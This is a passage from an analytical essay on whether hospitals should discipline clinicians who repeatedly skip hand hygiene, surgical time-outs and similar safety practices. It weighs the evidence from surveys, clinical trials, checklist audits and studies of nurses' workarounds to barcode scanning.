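7. Therefore hospitals should penalise persistent refusal.

The first five premises are factual, although "serious" and "easy" require judgement about how much trouble a hospital may ask of its staff. The sixth premise is moral, and the conclusion depends on it. Wachter and Pronovost came closest to defending that premise when they wrote that no-blame "is not a moral imperative" but a tactic for achieving safe care, and sometimes the wrong one.

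This defence is practical, since Wachter and Pronovost wrote that the main reason for penalties was to save lives. If no-blame is only a tool, so is blame, and hospitals should use it only where it prevents harm. The whole case then depends on whether penalties work. Someone could instead argue that a doctor who knowingly endangers patients deserves a penalty even if it changes no one's behaviour. Wachter seems to have felt some of this too, since he complained on The Health Care Blog that hospitals met such conduct with shrugs instead of outrage.

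A practical defence also needs a premise missing from the list: that penalties would not do more harm than good. Some of the letters the journal printed in reply attacked the argument on this point, warning that punishment would lead people to hide violations. Others questioned the evidence for the rules themselves.

In 2009, the evidence supported some of the factual premises much better than others. For the first, Wachter and Pronovost cited about 100,000 deaths a year in the United States from infections that patients pick up during treatment, and about 4,000 operations a year at the wrong site. *Preventing medical errors* (2009), a summary of the article, quotes them as saying that strict infection control, including hand hygiene, could prevent those 100,000 deaths. This claim is too strong, because the figure estimates all deaths from such infections, and even perfect hygiene would not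 prevent every one. The premise holds if hand cleaning prevents a substantial number of them, which is much easier to believe.

Wachter supported the second premise with an observation from his own rounds, writing that he found it hard to accept "it's a systems problem" after walking past alcohol gel dispensers every two feet. Some hospitals had worked on hand hygiene for as long as a decade. But Goldmann had complained only three years earlier that many hospitals did not properly teach hand-cleaning technique, and a dispenser by the bed does not help a nurse who has too many patients. Someone has to check this premise for each hospital, and probably for each ward.

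The third premise looks weak at the authors' own hospitals. Pronovost wrote in the Armstrong Institute's *Health care needs greater accountability, not excuses* (2011) that Johns Hopkins Hospital had raised hand hygiene compliance from 30% to 80%. It had trained staff, reported rates to each unit and put up pictures of patients with the words "please wash". He wrote that it had not held anyone accountable. Wachter's hospital, at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), raised compliance from the 50% range to more than 90% with education, audits, feedback and financial incentives. Other hospitals had less success with similar campaigns. Still, a hospital stuck at 50% should check whether it has really tried what these two hospitals did before it concludes that persuasion has failed.

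The fourth premise has better evidence. Public Citizen, an American consumer group, examined reports to the National Practitioner Data Bank, a federal record of disciplined doctors. It found that by December 2007, almost half of US hospitals had never reported a sanction against a doctor's privileges. Hospitals had filed an average of about 650 reports a year, while the government had expected 5,000. Public Citizen attributed this to hospitals failing to report, so they may have disciplined more doctors than the figures show. Hospitals also don't have to report restrictions lasting 30 days or less, so the figures leave out short suspensions. Still, the figures are consistent with what Wachter and Pronovost said they had seen.

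The fifth premise had the least support. If no hospital was enforcing penalties, there were no results to cite, so Wachter and Pronovost had to rely on a plausible account of why clinicians ignore rules. As Neerukonda (2011) summarises it in *Medical Error and Individual Accountability*, when nothing happens to people who skip a practice, others may conclude that the practice does not work and not bother to change their habits. A later review, *Hand hygiene strategies*, agreed that low compliance was now "largely an accountability problem", but added that some clinicians ignore the rules because they think they are too busy. A penalty might persuade a doctor who thinks hand cleaning is not worth the bother, but it would not give a busy doctor more time. The hospitals that later tried penalties provide better evidence on this premise than anyone had in 2009.

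### When a hospital may punish

Wachter and Pronovost did not want hospitals to start suspending people straight away. In his 2012 paper, Wachter listed six conditions that a hospital should meet first:

- The safety problem is important.
- Strong evidence shows that the practice makes harm less likely.
- The hospital has educated clinicians about the practice and the evidence.
- The hospital has changed its system to make the practice easy, and has dealt with any unexpected side effects.
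- Physicians understand which behaviours they will have to answer for.
- The hospital has a fair and transparent auditing system.

The 2009 article listed eight conditions. A Johns Hopkins press release, reprinted by Claims Journal, mentions two of them: the hospital must first have tried to fix underlying problems in its system, and it must have tried retraining and counselling. The 2012 list also includes fixing the system, but it doesn't include counselling, because educating the whole staff is different from counselling one doctor after she has broken the rule.

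Wachter probably left the individual warning out of the 2012 list to keep it short. In *Is it time to put "no blame" in the corner?* (Today's Hospitalist, 2009), he said he meant people who repeatedly ignore sensible standards "and have been warned and educated". But a hospital that applied the 2012 list literally could suspend a doctor after her first bad audit. The list should include the warning again, because without it nobody can tell a persistent violator from someone who did not know how badly she was doing.

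Most of these conditions require a hospital to check the factual premises for itself. The requirements for clear rules and fair audits protect the clinician. Surprisingly, none of the six conditions requires evidence that a penalty would improve compliance.

The audit is probably the hardest condition to meet. Some hospitals use covert observers, but *Effectiveness of a Ward level target accountability strategy for hand hygiene* points out that a hospital cannot use them if its audits identify individuals. When Today's Hospitalist asked Wachter what kind of auditing would be needed for penalties, he said he did not think anyone knew the right mix of peer pressure and outside checks. He also admitted that his own group did little random auditing of its handovers and that he would probably find "a few surprises" if it did more.

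### The proposed penalties

The table lists the specific penalties, combining the press release with Landro's (2009) account in *Safety Gurus*, on the Wall Street Journal's health blog.

| Practice | Penalty for repeated failure |
|---|---|
| Hand hygiene | Retraining, and a week without patient care or pay |
| Handing over a patient to another clinician | A week without privileges |
| Time-out before surgery | Retraining, and two weeks without operating-room access or pay |
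| Marking the surgical site | Two weeks without privileges |
| Using and signing a checklist when inserting a catheter | Similar retraining and suspension |

A week's pay is about 2% of a year's, and two weeks' is about 4%. These are moderate sums for a senior doctor, and the embarrassment of a suspension would probably hurt more. But suspending a surgeon for two weeks also affects patients, whose operations must be postponed or given to another surgeon. The hospital may lose revenue too, which gives it a reason to be lenient with its busiest surgeons.

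The retraining is a little odd. Under these rules, a hospital educates and counsels clinicians before suspending them, so another class is unlikely to teach them anything new. Pronovost described the scheme as a starting point that hospitals could adapt to their circumstances, and neither the one-week nor the two-week suspension seems to be based on evidence about what length works.

### Unsigned paperwork

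The 2009 article also includes Wachter's complaint that hospitals suspended doctors for unsigned discharge summaries but not for breaking safety rules. According to Landro, this was because hospitals punished the lapses that cost them money. Insurers require a signed summary before they pay the bill.

The comparison rebuts the claim that hospitals cannot discipline doctors, since they already do so over paperwork and doctors put up with it. It is also hard to defend treating paperwork as more important than preventing infection.

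But the two kinds of suspension work differently. Records show whether a summary is signed, so there is little to argue about, and the doctor can usually end the suspension by signing. Someone has to observe a doctor failing to clean his hands before an examination, and he cannot correct the lapse afterwards. A week's suspension for it therefore punishes a past act and needs much better proof. Hospitals could make such suspensions more like those for paperwork by suspending a surgeon only until he agrees to pause for time-outs, and then checking that he does.

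### The pilot who refuses a checklist

The other favourite comparison was aviation. Wachter asked Chesley Sullenberger, the airline captain who landed a jet on the Hudson River in 2009, what would happen to a pilot who refused to complete a pre-flight checklist. Sullenberger said the co-pilot would never agree to take off, and the pilot would lose his job. Wachter concluded that once the aviation industry accepts a safety procedure, following it is no longer optional.

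A reader of The Health Care Blog replied that pilots, unlike doctors, have a personal reason to follow procedures, because they will be on the plane if it crashes. Neerukonda notes that pilots are also employees, while many doctors worked for themselves. The employment difference has shrunk since 2009, but the difference in personal risk remains.

The comparison with aviation also fits time-outs better than hand hygiene. Like a time-out, a pre-flight checklist is done once, at a fixed moment, with a colleague taking part. Aviation has no obvious equivalent of hand cleaning.

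In Sullenberger's answer, the co-pilot refuses to go along, so the plane stays on the ground, and the employer dismisses the pilot afterwards. Operating room staff already enforce at least one rule in a similar way. Elaine Larson, a nursing professor at Columbia University, told CMAJ, the Canadian medical journal, that staff would throw out even a chief surgeon who skipped cleaning the patient's skin before an operation. She said that on ordinary wards, a nurse would very rarely tell a doctor that he had not washed his hands.

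The aviation comparison therefore supports letting a nurse stop an operation as much as it supports suspending the surgeon afterwards. The two are partly linked, because a nurse will be more willing to refuse if she knows the hospital will back her against the surgeon. But a strong custom about one rule does not automatically spread to others, since surgeons who would never operate on unprepared skin were skipping time-outs in the same rooms.

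### Doctors and nurses

Wachter and Pronovost wanted physicians, nurses and technicians to face the same consequences, whoever employed them, to end the double standard between doctors and nurses. Wachter told Today's Hospitalist that the rules had to apply equally to a ward nurse and "the chief of neurosurgery".

This is an incomplete argument for penalties, because a hospital could also treat everyone equally by no longer punishing nurses. But a hospital that fires nurses for conduct it overlooks in doctors cannot defend the existing system as a no-blame approach that penalties would spoil. Written rules with a warning and a fair audit could even be an improvement for its nurses, provided that the hospital also applies them to surgeons. Otherwise, the new rules would just give managers another way to punish nurses.

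### The threat of outside regulation

Wachter and Pronovost also warned that if the profession did not discipline its own members, regulators and state legislators would see "no blame" as doctors protecting one another, and would step in with "blunt and often politicized sticks". This gives doctors a self-interested reason to accept penalties, but it does not show whether patients would be worse off under outside regulation. Some experts thought patients would be better off.

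One of them was Lucian Leape, whom many regard as the father of the patient safety movement in the United States. According to the Harvard School of Public Health's *Regulations needed to compel safer hospital practices* (2013), Leape wanted a federal agency to force hospitals to adopt safer practices, and said he would bet on "brute force, and that is regulation". He still opposed punishing people for mistakes, but in an earlier interview that Wachter quotes, he said that when a doctor does not follow the standards, "something has to happen", and that nothing did at the time.

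The outside pressure that did come fell mostly on hospitals. Wachter wrote in 2012 that Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans, was about to start penalising hospitals, but not individual clinicians, for poor results on safety and quality. He expected hospitals to pass the pressure down to their units and sometimes to individual doctors. In 2018, Joint Commission inspectors began citing every missed hand cleaning they saw, and the citations again went to the hospital. Doctors who ignored the rule therefore had very little to fear from these penalties, even though hospital managers had a reason to act.

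### Would suspending one doctor be enough?

Critics told Wachter that a hospital enforcing these rules would have to fire half its medical staff. He replied in the Today's Hospitalist interview that he suspected a hospital would need to suspend only one physician.

He offered this only as a guess, and it is more plausible for time-outs. A surgeon who hears that a colleague was barred from operating for two weeks knows that half a dozen people will see him the next time he refuses to stop. Doctors on the wards are unobserved most of the time, so they learn little from a colleague's suspension about their own chance of being caught.

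The fear about half the staff also had some basis. If a hospital's doctors clean their hands about half the times they should, and the hospital acts against anyone whose rate falls below 70%, the first audit will flag nearly everyone. Wachter's guess can be right only if almost all of them improve after a warning, in which case the threat will have produced most of the improvement. Otherwise, the hospital cannot suspend them all and still treat its patients, so it will have to pick a few to punish as examples, which is hard to do fairly.

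### Who supports penalties

Wachter and three colleagues at UCSF then asked clinicians and patients how to respond to three lapses: not cleaning one's hands before seeing a patient, not assessing a patient's risk of falling, and not properly conducting a time-out. *Responding to Clinicians Who Fail to Follow Patient Safety Practices* (Driver, Katz and colleagues, 2014) reports how many documented lapses of each kind respondents thought would justify various responses. These ranged from an email to the clinician to dismissal, and included naming the clinician on a public website, a fine, and suspension without pay.

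Of the 287 people who received the questionnaire, 183 completed it: 61 nurses, 47 medical students, 33 residents (doctors in specialist training), 22 attending physicians (fully qualified doctors) and 20 patients. All five groups accepted giving the clinician feedback. For every lapse, they supported penalties more often than public naming. This surprised the researchers, who had expected public naming to seem milder.

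Respondents supported penalties much more strongly for skipped time-outs than for missed hand cleaning, with an odds ratio of 4.29 (95% confidence interval 2.97 to 6.20). If half of them accepted penalties for missed hand cleaning, for example, about 81% would accept them for skipped time-outs. Chance is very unlikely to explain a difference this large. Respondents also thought skipped time-outs were the most dangerous of the three lapses and missed hand cleaning the least. That ranking is reasonable if they were thinking about a single lapse, but hospital infections kill far more people in total than wrong-site surgery does.

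Patients and attending physicians were about equally likely to accept penalties at some point, while residents, students and nurses were much less likely to do so. Patients also wanted penalties after fewer lapses than those three groups did. For time-outs and fall assessments, they wanted them after fewer lapses than attending physicians did, too. The comparison included only 20 patients, so the size of these differences is uncertain. For example, the odds that a resident accepted penalties were 0.09 times those of a patient, but the interval runs from 0.03 to 0.32.

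Support for penalties may be less firm than the survey suggests. Driver and colleagues counted anyone who would accept a fine, a suspension or a dismissal after any number of lapses as favouring penalties, and the highest number respondents could choose was "16 or more". A nurse who would fine a colleague only after the sixteenth missed hand cleaning therefore counts the same as a patient who would dismiss that colleague after the first. The physicians surveyed also all worked in internal medicine, so those who approved of penalties for skipped time-outs were mostly endorsing penalties for surgeons.

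Driver and colleagues concluded that clinicians and patients "now believe" in accountability after a decade of no-blame. But they had no earlier survey to compare theirs with. All their respondents came from academic medical centres in one city, and the physicians came from Wachter's own department. The researchers acknowledged that doctors might vote differently on a real policy. They also left out mandatory retraining as a possible response, although the 2009 proposal included it.

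Managers, who would have to impose the penalties, were divided. McInnes, Phillips and colleagues (2014) interviewed 13 senior managers at a 350-bed teaching hospital in Sydney for *A qualitative study of senior hospital managers' views*. Some thought penalties for repeated hand hygiene failures were overdue. One called disciplinary action "the elephant in the room", and another could not understand why it was taking so long when the stakes were so high. Several wanted hospitals to report persistent offenders to the boards that register health professionals.

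Others said that staff took shortcuts because they were running late, or said that staff did not consciously refuse to wash their hands. One pointed out that there were not enough doctors and nurses as it was. Managers of physiotherapy and similar services said that the five moments hardly fitted their work, since a therapist with ten patients in a group cannot clean her hands between every brief contact. Audits in those areas gave very low scores. If a hospital used the same audits for discipline, it could punish people for breaking a rule that nobody had adapted to their job.

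All 13 agreed that if the hospital did discipline people, the measures should become more severe with each breach. The first step would be a warning and more education, followed by a meeting where the person had to explain herself to her manager or an infection control nurse, and finally suspension until she could demonstrate compliance, or dismissal in the worst cases. They were generally against fines. These steps start more gently than the American proposal and end more harshly, and the suspension lasts until the person improves instead of for a fixed week. Thirteen people at one hospital are too few to show what managers in general think, but their objections are specific enough to be useful to anyone drafting a policy.

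Some doctors liked the 2009 argument but doubted it would work in practice. Robert Bessler, who ran a large company that supplied doctors to hospitals, told The Hospitalist (2009) that he applauded the sentiment but that it "may be hard to implement", partly because hospitals did not want to anger the physicians who brought in patients. He thought the best "stick" was to show doctors their own performance figures, because doctors tend to be competitive. *Current challenges and future perspectives for patient safety in surgery* called for a "culture of individual accountability", but asked senior surgeons to set an example and did not propose a scale of penalties. More recently, *Fostering hand disinfections in medical facilities* concluded only that an ethical justification for punishment "cannot be completely ruled out".

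### What Wachter and Pronovost wrote later

Pronovost soon put more emphasis on managers. In a 2011 post for the Armstrong Institute, the patient safety centre he directed at Johns Hopkins, he described meeting an energy executive who had caught an infection after a joint replacement and returned to hospital four times. Pronovost proudly told him that hand hygiene at Johns Hopkins had reached 80%. When the executive pointed out that staff were therefore failing one time in five and asked where the accountability was, Pronovost admitted that there was none.

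He proposed a chain of accountability in which hospital leaders would hold department heads responsible for their results, department heads would hold unit leaders responsible, and there would be "real consequences" when a unit missed its goals. Every unit would also get staff with time to work on quality and leaders with the skills to do it. He had good reason to focus on units, because compliance at his hospital was 30% in some and 100% in others. If the problem were mainly stubborn individuals, they would have to be concentrated in certain wards. He also wanted clinicians to remind one another to wash their hands, and wrote that accountability from above should supplement professional norms without replacing them.

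Wachter moved in the same direction in 2012, when he warned that a hospital can easily push individual accountability "too far down the organisational chain". But *The 'Must Do' List* (2015), which he wrote for the board of the Lucian Leape Institute, a patient safety body, endorsed a harsher penalty than any in the 2009 article. It argued that clinicians should have no "individual veto" over certain well-established practices. It said hospitals should expect 100% compliance, with rare exceptions such as emergencies, and be willing to dismiss clinicians for "deliberate and repetitive non-compliance".

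The board hoped that professionalism would make most of this unnecessary. But a 100% standard is awkward to enforce, because a doctor who complies 95% of the time would fail it despite doing very well. A hospital would need a lower threshold for discipline, and the board did not suggest one. The board also asked the Joint Commission and Medicare to adopt the standards, so Wachter was now inviting in the kind of regulators he and Pronovost had hoped to keep out.

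At the same time, the list of practices became shorter. *The top patient safety strategies that can be encouraged for adoption now* (Shekelle, Pronovost and Wachter, 2013) still included both hand hygiene and checklists to prevent surgical complications among the practices with strong evidence. The 2015 list had only hand hygiene and flu vaccination for health care workers. The board had considered adding surgical checklists, which normally include a time-out, but decided against it after studies found that universal adherence was difficult and did not always improve outcomes. It still gave wilful failure to complete a required checklist as an example of blameworthy conduct. A hospital that requires the checklist could therefore still discipline a surgeon who refuses to use it, but the board was no longer confident enough in the evidence to say every hospital should require it.

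## Which safety rules are sound enough to enforce

The first premise of Wachter and Pronovost's October 2009 article is that the practice being enforced prevents serious harm. That premise had already failed for one widely promoted rule by the time the article appeared. In a letter to the journal, the physician Harry Peled (2010) described the case and asked who would decide which practices were critical to safety.

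### Tight glucose control

Critically ill patients often have high blood sugar, and those with very high levels are more likely to die. Tight glucose control means giving them enough insulin to lower their blood sugar to the normal range. It became popular after a 2001 trial in Leuven, Belgium, found that it reduced deaths among intensive care patients, most of whom had had surgery. In 2006 a second trial at the same centre did not reproduce the benefit in non-surgical patients, as Wiki Journal Club's *NICE-SUGAR* recounts. Many professional organisations recommended tight control anyway. Peled recalled that doctors who objected were told they were not keeping up with evidence-based medicine.

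The NICE-SUGAR Study Investigators (2009), in *Intensive versus Conventional Glucose Control in Critically Ill Patients*, tested the practice in 42 hospitals, with most of the patients in Australia and New Zealand. They randomly assigned 6,104 adults who were likely to need at least three days of intensive care to one of two blood glucose targets. In the intensive group, staff aimed for 81 to 108 milligrams per decilitre. In the conventional group, they gave insulin only when blood glucose rose above 180.

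Within 90 days, 27.5% of the intensive group and 24.9% of the conventional group had died. The odds ratio was 1.14 (95% confidence interval 1.02 to 1.28), so the size of the harm is uncertain, but a worthwhile benefit is very unlikely. If the observed difference is accurate, there was one extra death for every 38 patients treated intensively. Dangerously low blood sugar occurred in 6.8% of the intensive group and 0.5% of the conventional group. Staff knew each patient's target, but this matters less than usual when the outcome is death.

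A hospital that fined doctors for ignoring the tight blood sugar target would therefore have punished them for protecting their patients. The doctors also had good reasons for ignoring it. The investigators' list of barriers to wider adoption included the risk of low blood sugar and doubts about whether some of the earlier results applied elsewhere.

Enforcement would also have made the mistake harder to discover. The trial needed hospitals willing to give half their patients the looser target, and a hospital that punished doctors for using that target could not have taken part.

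### The reply to Peled

Wachter and Pronovost replied that hospitals should "err on the side of parsimony" in choosing which practices to enforce. They wrote that an enforced practice should be relatively easy to follow and have strong, enduring evidence behind it, and that other approaches should already have been tried and failed. They thought hand hygiene easily met these conditions. They wrote that tight glucose control and the timing of certain medicines seemed better suited to education, feedback and computerised advice.

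This would at least have spared the doctors who resisted tight control from suspension. But it is strange to recommend education for a practice that a large trial had just found harmful. The case for tight glucose control lasted eight years, and the reply doesn't explain how long evidence must last before it counts as enduring. It also doesn't answer Peled's question about who decides.

### Does hand hygiene prevent infections?

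Much of the evidence on hand cleaning comes from hospitals that improved compliance and tracked infections, because it would be unethical to tell half a hospital's staff to stop cleaning their hands. A teaching hospital in rural New Hampshire raised compliance from 41% to 87% between 2006 and 2008 with audits, monthly feedback, more dispensers, training and visible support from its leaders. Infections fell from 4.8 to 3.3 per 1,000 patient-days.

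The hospital also tracked *Staphylococcus aureus* infections from the operating room, which the campaign was not expected to affect much. Those infections rose while others with the same bacterium fell. If the general decline had come from healthier patients or a change in how the hospital counted infections, operating room infections would probably have fallen too. The difference makes it more likely that cleaner hands caused the decline, although the hospital had no comparison group.

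The benefit of improving hand hygiene compliance that is already high is less clear. *Reduction of Healthcare-Associated Infections by Exceeding High Compliance with Hand Hygiene Practices* (Sickbert-Bennett, DiBiase and colleagues, 2016), a study in a journal of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, covers an 853-bed hospital in North Carolina where compliance rose from above 80% to above 95%. The hospital asked all its staff, from surgeons to housekeepers, to observe one another and give feedback on the spot. More than 4,000 people made over 140,000 observations in 17 months. The researchers reported 197 fewer infections and an estimated 22 fewer deaths over that time.

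Their other results are weaker. When they compared compliance and infections unit by unit, a 10% improvement in hand hygiene was associated with 6% fewer infections, but the p-value was 0.086, so the link could be due to chance. They found no link with infections resistant to several drugs. The average infection rate during the programme did not differ significantly from the average in the nine months before it. Infections may have been unusually high when the programme began and then returned to normal.

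There is better evidence for raising hand-hygiene compliance from poor to good than from good to nearly perfect. Sickbert-Bennett and colleagues cite earlier research in which infections fell as compliance rose from 48% to 66%. This supports acting against a doctor who cleans his hands a third of the time, but gives little support to punishing one who does so 85% of the time, or to the 100% standard that Wachter later endorsed.

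Even a very careless doctor may account for few infections. Suppose a hospital has 500 infections a year and 1,000 clinical staff who all have equal contact with patients. If one doctor raises his compliance from 30% to 90%, the hospital's overall rate rises by 0.06 percentage points. If infections fall by 6% for every ten-point rise in the overall rate, he would prevent one infection every five or six years. A doctor who treats very vulnerable patients would prevent more. But the main benefit of enforcing the rule would have to come from its effect on everyone else.

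The North Carolina hospital got above 95% through reminders from colleagues. Like UCSF, it is an example of what a hospital can try before penalties.

### When exactly must hands be clean?

In another letter to the journal, the safety researcher Sidney Dekker and Thomas Hugh, a doctor in Sydney, objected that there was uncertainty about "when and how hands should be washed" (Dekker and Hugh, 2010). Their main argument was about concealment, but the uncertainty also matters because a hospital should not suspend someone under a rule whose details are in dispute.

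The North Carolina hospital replaced the detailed list with a simple instruction to clean hands on entering and leaving a patient's room. Sickbert-Bennett and colleagues estimated that this covers about 87% of the occasions in WHO's five moments. The other 13% come before a clean procedure or after exposure to body fluids, and are probably among the most dangerous. A nurse who cleans her hands at the door, takes the patient's pulse and then connects an intravenous line has followed the North Carolina rule, but WHO's five moments also require her to clean them again before touching the line.

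However, the disagreement is mostly about how many further cleanings to require. Both rules tell a doctor to clean his hands when he comes in to examine a patient and again when he has finished. A hospital could teach all five moments and discipline people only for missing these two. That would leave some serious lapses unpunished, but no doctor could reasonably claim not to know what the hospital expected.

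### Surgical checklists in two large studies

The standard surgical checklist comes from WHO and has 19 items, which the team goes through before anaesthesia, before the incision and before the patient leaves the room. During the middle stage, the time-out, team members make the usual confirmations, introduce themselves, discuss what might go wrong, and check that the patient has had any necessary antibiotics and that the right scans are on display.

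Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, introduced a surgical safety checklist in eight hospitals, in cities ranging from Seattle and London to Manila and Ifakara in Tanzania. Deaths and complications fell sharply, and thousands of hospitals adopted the checklist. Ontario then required its hospitals to report publicly how often they used one. This allowed Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, to compare outcomes across almost the whole province for the three months before and the three months after each hospital introduced a checklist.

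| | WHO study | Ontario study |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 8 | 101 |
| Before the checklist | 3,733 patients | 109,341 operations |
| After the checklist | 3,955 patients | 106,370 operations |
| Deaths | 1.5% → 0.8% | 0.71% → 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0% → 7.0% | 3.86% → 3.82% |

Neither change in Ontario was statistically significant. The confidence interval for deaths runs from a 20% reduction in the odds to a 3% increase, so the checklist may have saved some lives there. But it did not come close to halving deaths, which it had appeared to do in the WHO study.

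There were already reasons to doubt that the checklist caused all of the improvement in the WHO study. The study had no control group, and the participating teams knew it was under way. In the four richer hospitals, the death rate fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, which could be chance, although the fall in complications was statistically significant.

Haynes and colleagues tracked six safety measures, including spoken confirmation of the patient's identity and the operation site. At one hospital, staff were already confirming identity and site in every operation before the checklist was introduced, and they carried out all six measures for 94% of patients both before and after. Complications there still fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. Better teamwork or extra care during a study might explain the drop, but the identity check cannot, because it did not change.

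The Ontario result has two main explanations, with different consequences for penalties. One is that the checklist does much less than people had hoped, and the other is that staff often did not really carry it out. The hospitals reported compliance of 98% or more from mid-2010, but Lucian Leape replied in an editorial that they were unlikely to be achieving this, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*.

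Urbach and colleagues describe a Dutch hospital where staff fully completed the checklist in only 39% of operations after it became mandatory. Compared with before the checklist, the odds of dying fell by more than half for those patients but did not fall for patients whose checklist was incomplete or missing. Urbach and colleagues warn that selection probably accounts for much of this pattern, so it supports the second explanation less strongly than it appears to. For example, teams may skip the checklist in emergencies, when patients are more likely to die anyway.

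Urbach also suggested, in HospiMedica's *Surgical Checklists Less Effective Than Previously Assumed*, that a checklist might transform a hospital that chose it but do less in one ordered to use it. If he is right, penalties are a poor way to get the benefit, because it is much harder to force a surgeon to care about the answers than to make him stop and recite the items.

### How a checklist gets ticked but not done

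Nancy Baxter, who had worked on the Ontario study, later helped investigate how checklist records were produced. In *Surgical safety checklist compliance process as a moral hazard*, Facey, Baxter and colleagues (2024) observed 51 operations at a large teaching hospital in the province between 2017 and 2019. The hospital measured compliance from an electronic form that a nurse filled in. Nurses often ticked every box in advance, and one had completed the form while the team was still putting the patient to sleep.

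Ticking boxes for checks that had not been done was a sensible response to a badly designed system. If a nurse left a box empty, the computer could send it back weeks later as an error for her to correct, when she no longer remembered the operation. The alert went to whichever nurse had finished the chart, even if a different nurse had been in the room. The form highlighted "yes" in red, and most nurses did not see "no" as a realistic answer. The nurses all agreed that the team never held the final debriefing, but its box was always ticked.

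The surgeon usually led the checklist, but the nurse had to confirm on a form that it was done. Facey and colleagues never saw a surgeon pause to check that the nurse could keep track. Nurses were reluctant to challenge surgeons, some of whom were rude to them. If the hospital had based discipline on these forms, it would have punished a nurse who honestly left a box empty but not a surgeon who skipped the checklist.

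Patients' records can greatly overstate how much of a safety checklist the team completed. Møller, Sørensen and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, filmed 45 gynaecological operations in Copenhagen and counted an item as done only if somebody said it aloud at the right time. The team held a time-out in every operation, typically for about 40 seconds, but covered only 47% of its items on average and never all of them. The patients' records showed 95%. The staff had agreed to be filmed, so they may well do less when there is no camera.

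Researchers can find some of the gap by checking patients' charts instead of filming. In *Comparing compliance with the WHO surgical safety checklist and complication rates*, the mandatory form was in 93% of charts, but only 22% of the forms were complete.

These findings affect what a hospital can fairly penalise. In Copenhagen, every team would have broken a rule that surgeons must cover every item. A surgeon who refused to stop at all would have stood out, because nobody else there refused.

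### Wrong-site surgery since the time-out

The WHO and Ontario studies did not count operations on the wrong patient or site as complications, so they provide little evidence about whether time-outs prevent these errors.

American hospitals reported 127 wrong surgeries in 2024, according to The Joint Commission's *Sentinel Event Data 2024 Annual Review* (2025). Of these, 86 were at the wrong site, including 48 on the wrong side of the body. The others involved the wrong patient, procedure or implant. None of the patients died as a result, but 36% of the cases caused severe permanent harm. The totals for the four previous years were 94, 118, 89 and 112. Because reporting is voluntary, the totals cannot establish whether wrong surgery is becoming more common. They are far below the 4,000 wrong-site operations a year that Wachter and Pronovost cited. Hospitals probably fail to report most cases,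 but that estimate may also be too high.

NHS England provisionally counted 166 wrong-site surgeries between April 2025 and March 2026. They were the largest group among 403 "never events", which are serious incidents that existing precautions ought to prevent. Of the 166, 38 were nerve blocks, 30 were other injections, and only six were incisions on the wrong side. An anaesthetist usually gives a nerve block before the surgeon is ready to cut, so the block needs its own pause, because a time-out just before the incision comes too late to prevent a wrong-site block.

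The number of never events has not fallen much. NHS England's *Never Events* report for 2021/22 lists 454 incidents of all kinds, and the 2022/23 report lists 426. The comparable provisional figure for 2025/26 is 416, which includes 13 doubtful cases that reviewers later excluded. English hospitals have used the surgical checklist since 2009, so it does not prevent every wrong-site operation, but nobody knows how many there would have been without it.

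The Joint Commission names missing or incomplete time-outs as one of the leading contributors to wrong surgery. They make up 10% of the 1,520 contributing factors that hospitals identified in 2024. That is about 150 entries for 127 cases, so some cases must have more than one, and readers cannot tell from the figure how many cases lacked a proper time-out. Showing that poor time-outs contribute to wrong surgery would also require a comparison with operations that went well. If other hospitals resemble the one in Copenhagen, investigators will find an incomplete time-out before almost any operation they examine.

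### A test for an enforceable rule

The three conditions in the reply to Peled are a good start, but they need to be more specific about evidence, and about what happens if the evidence is wrong. Before attaching penalties to a rule, a hospital could ask:

1. Have independent groups found that the practice reduces harm, including in ordinary hospitals that did not help to develop it?
2. If that evidence turned out to be wrong, would following the rule have done patients little or no harm?
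3. Does the rule apply to nearly every patient, without much need for clinical judgement?
4. Can someone see whether the clinician actually did it, without relying on a ticked box?
5. Is the practice easy to carry out where the clinician works, and has the hospital seriously tried milder remedies?

The answers should all be yes. The people answering should include some who did not promote the practice, and they should reconsider their answers whenever a large new study appears. Tight glucose control would have failed this test by 2006, three years before NICE-SUGAR. The second Leuven trial had not reproduced the drop in deaths, and doctors already knew that too much insulin was dangerous.

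Hand hygiene passes the first four questions, at least for cleaning hands before and after touching a patient. The studies are imperfect, but several hospitals have seen infections fall as compliance rose, and everyone accepts that hands carry germs from one patient to another. If researchers have overestimated the benefit, clinicians mainly lose half a minute each time they clean their hands. The answer to the fifth question depends on the ward, since some sound rules are hard to follow when a ward is busy.

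The full surgical checklist fails the first question because its benefit largely disappeared when a whole province adopted it. The time-out alone does better on the other questions because it is quick, applies to every operation and is visible to the whole team, but no study described here shows that it reduces wrong-site surgery. Clinicians and patients in the UCSF survey seemed to assume the reverse, since they were much more willing to penalise skipped time-outs than missed hand cleaning.

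A hospital can still make a reasonable case for penalising a surgeon who repeatedly refuses to pause for the safety check. The pause takes less than a minute, and his refusal prevents everyone else in the room from doing the check. But that case rests on common sense about how mistakes happen, so the hospital should penalise only outright refusal and handle problems with the rest of the checklist through training.

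## Whether working conditions explain the violation

Wachter and Pronovost would penalise clinicians only after the hospital has made the safe practice easy. They assume that anyone who still skips it is making a personal choice. But a hospital can easily think it has made the practice easy when it hasn't. For example, a manager who sees a dispenser on the wall may not know that it is often empty.

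### Fifteen ways around a barcode scanner

Some of the best evidence on this concerns medicines. In many hospitals, a nurse has to scan the barcodes on a drug and on the patient's wristband before giving the drug. A computer compares both with the prescription and alerts her if the patient, drug, dose, route or time is wrong. She can then correct the mistake, or override the alert and enter a reason.

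Nurses often use workarounds, informal ways of getting work done that bypass a rule or a device. Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008), in *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, studied them at five American hospitals between 2003 and 2006. They watched nurses give medicines, interviewed staff, sat in on meetings, and analysed a month of override records from four of the hospitals, covering more than 300,000 doses. They found 15 kinds of workaround.

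Seven kinds involved skipping a step, such as giving a drug without scanning the wristband, or confirming a colleague's high-risk drug without looking at it. One was doing steps in the wrong order, such as recording a tablet as given before the patient had swallowed it. The other seven involved adding or changing a step without permission. Some nurses stuck spare copies of patients' barcodes to doorframes, supply cupboards and clipboards, or wore several on their sleeves. They could then scan a copy without going near the patient, and the computer would record a correct match.

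Koppel and colleagues linked the workarounds to 31 probable causes, which they sorted into five groups.

| Kind of cause | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
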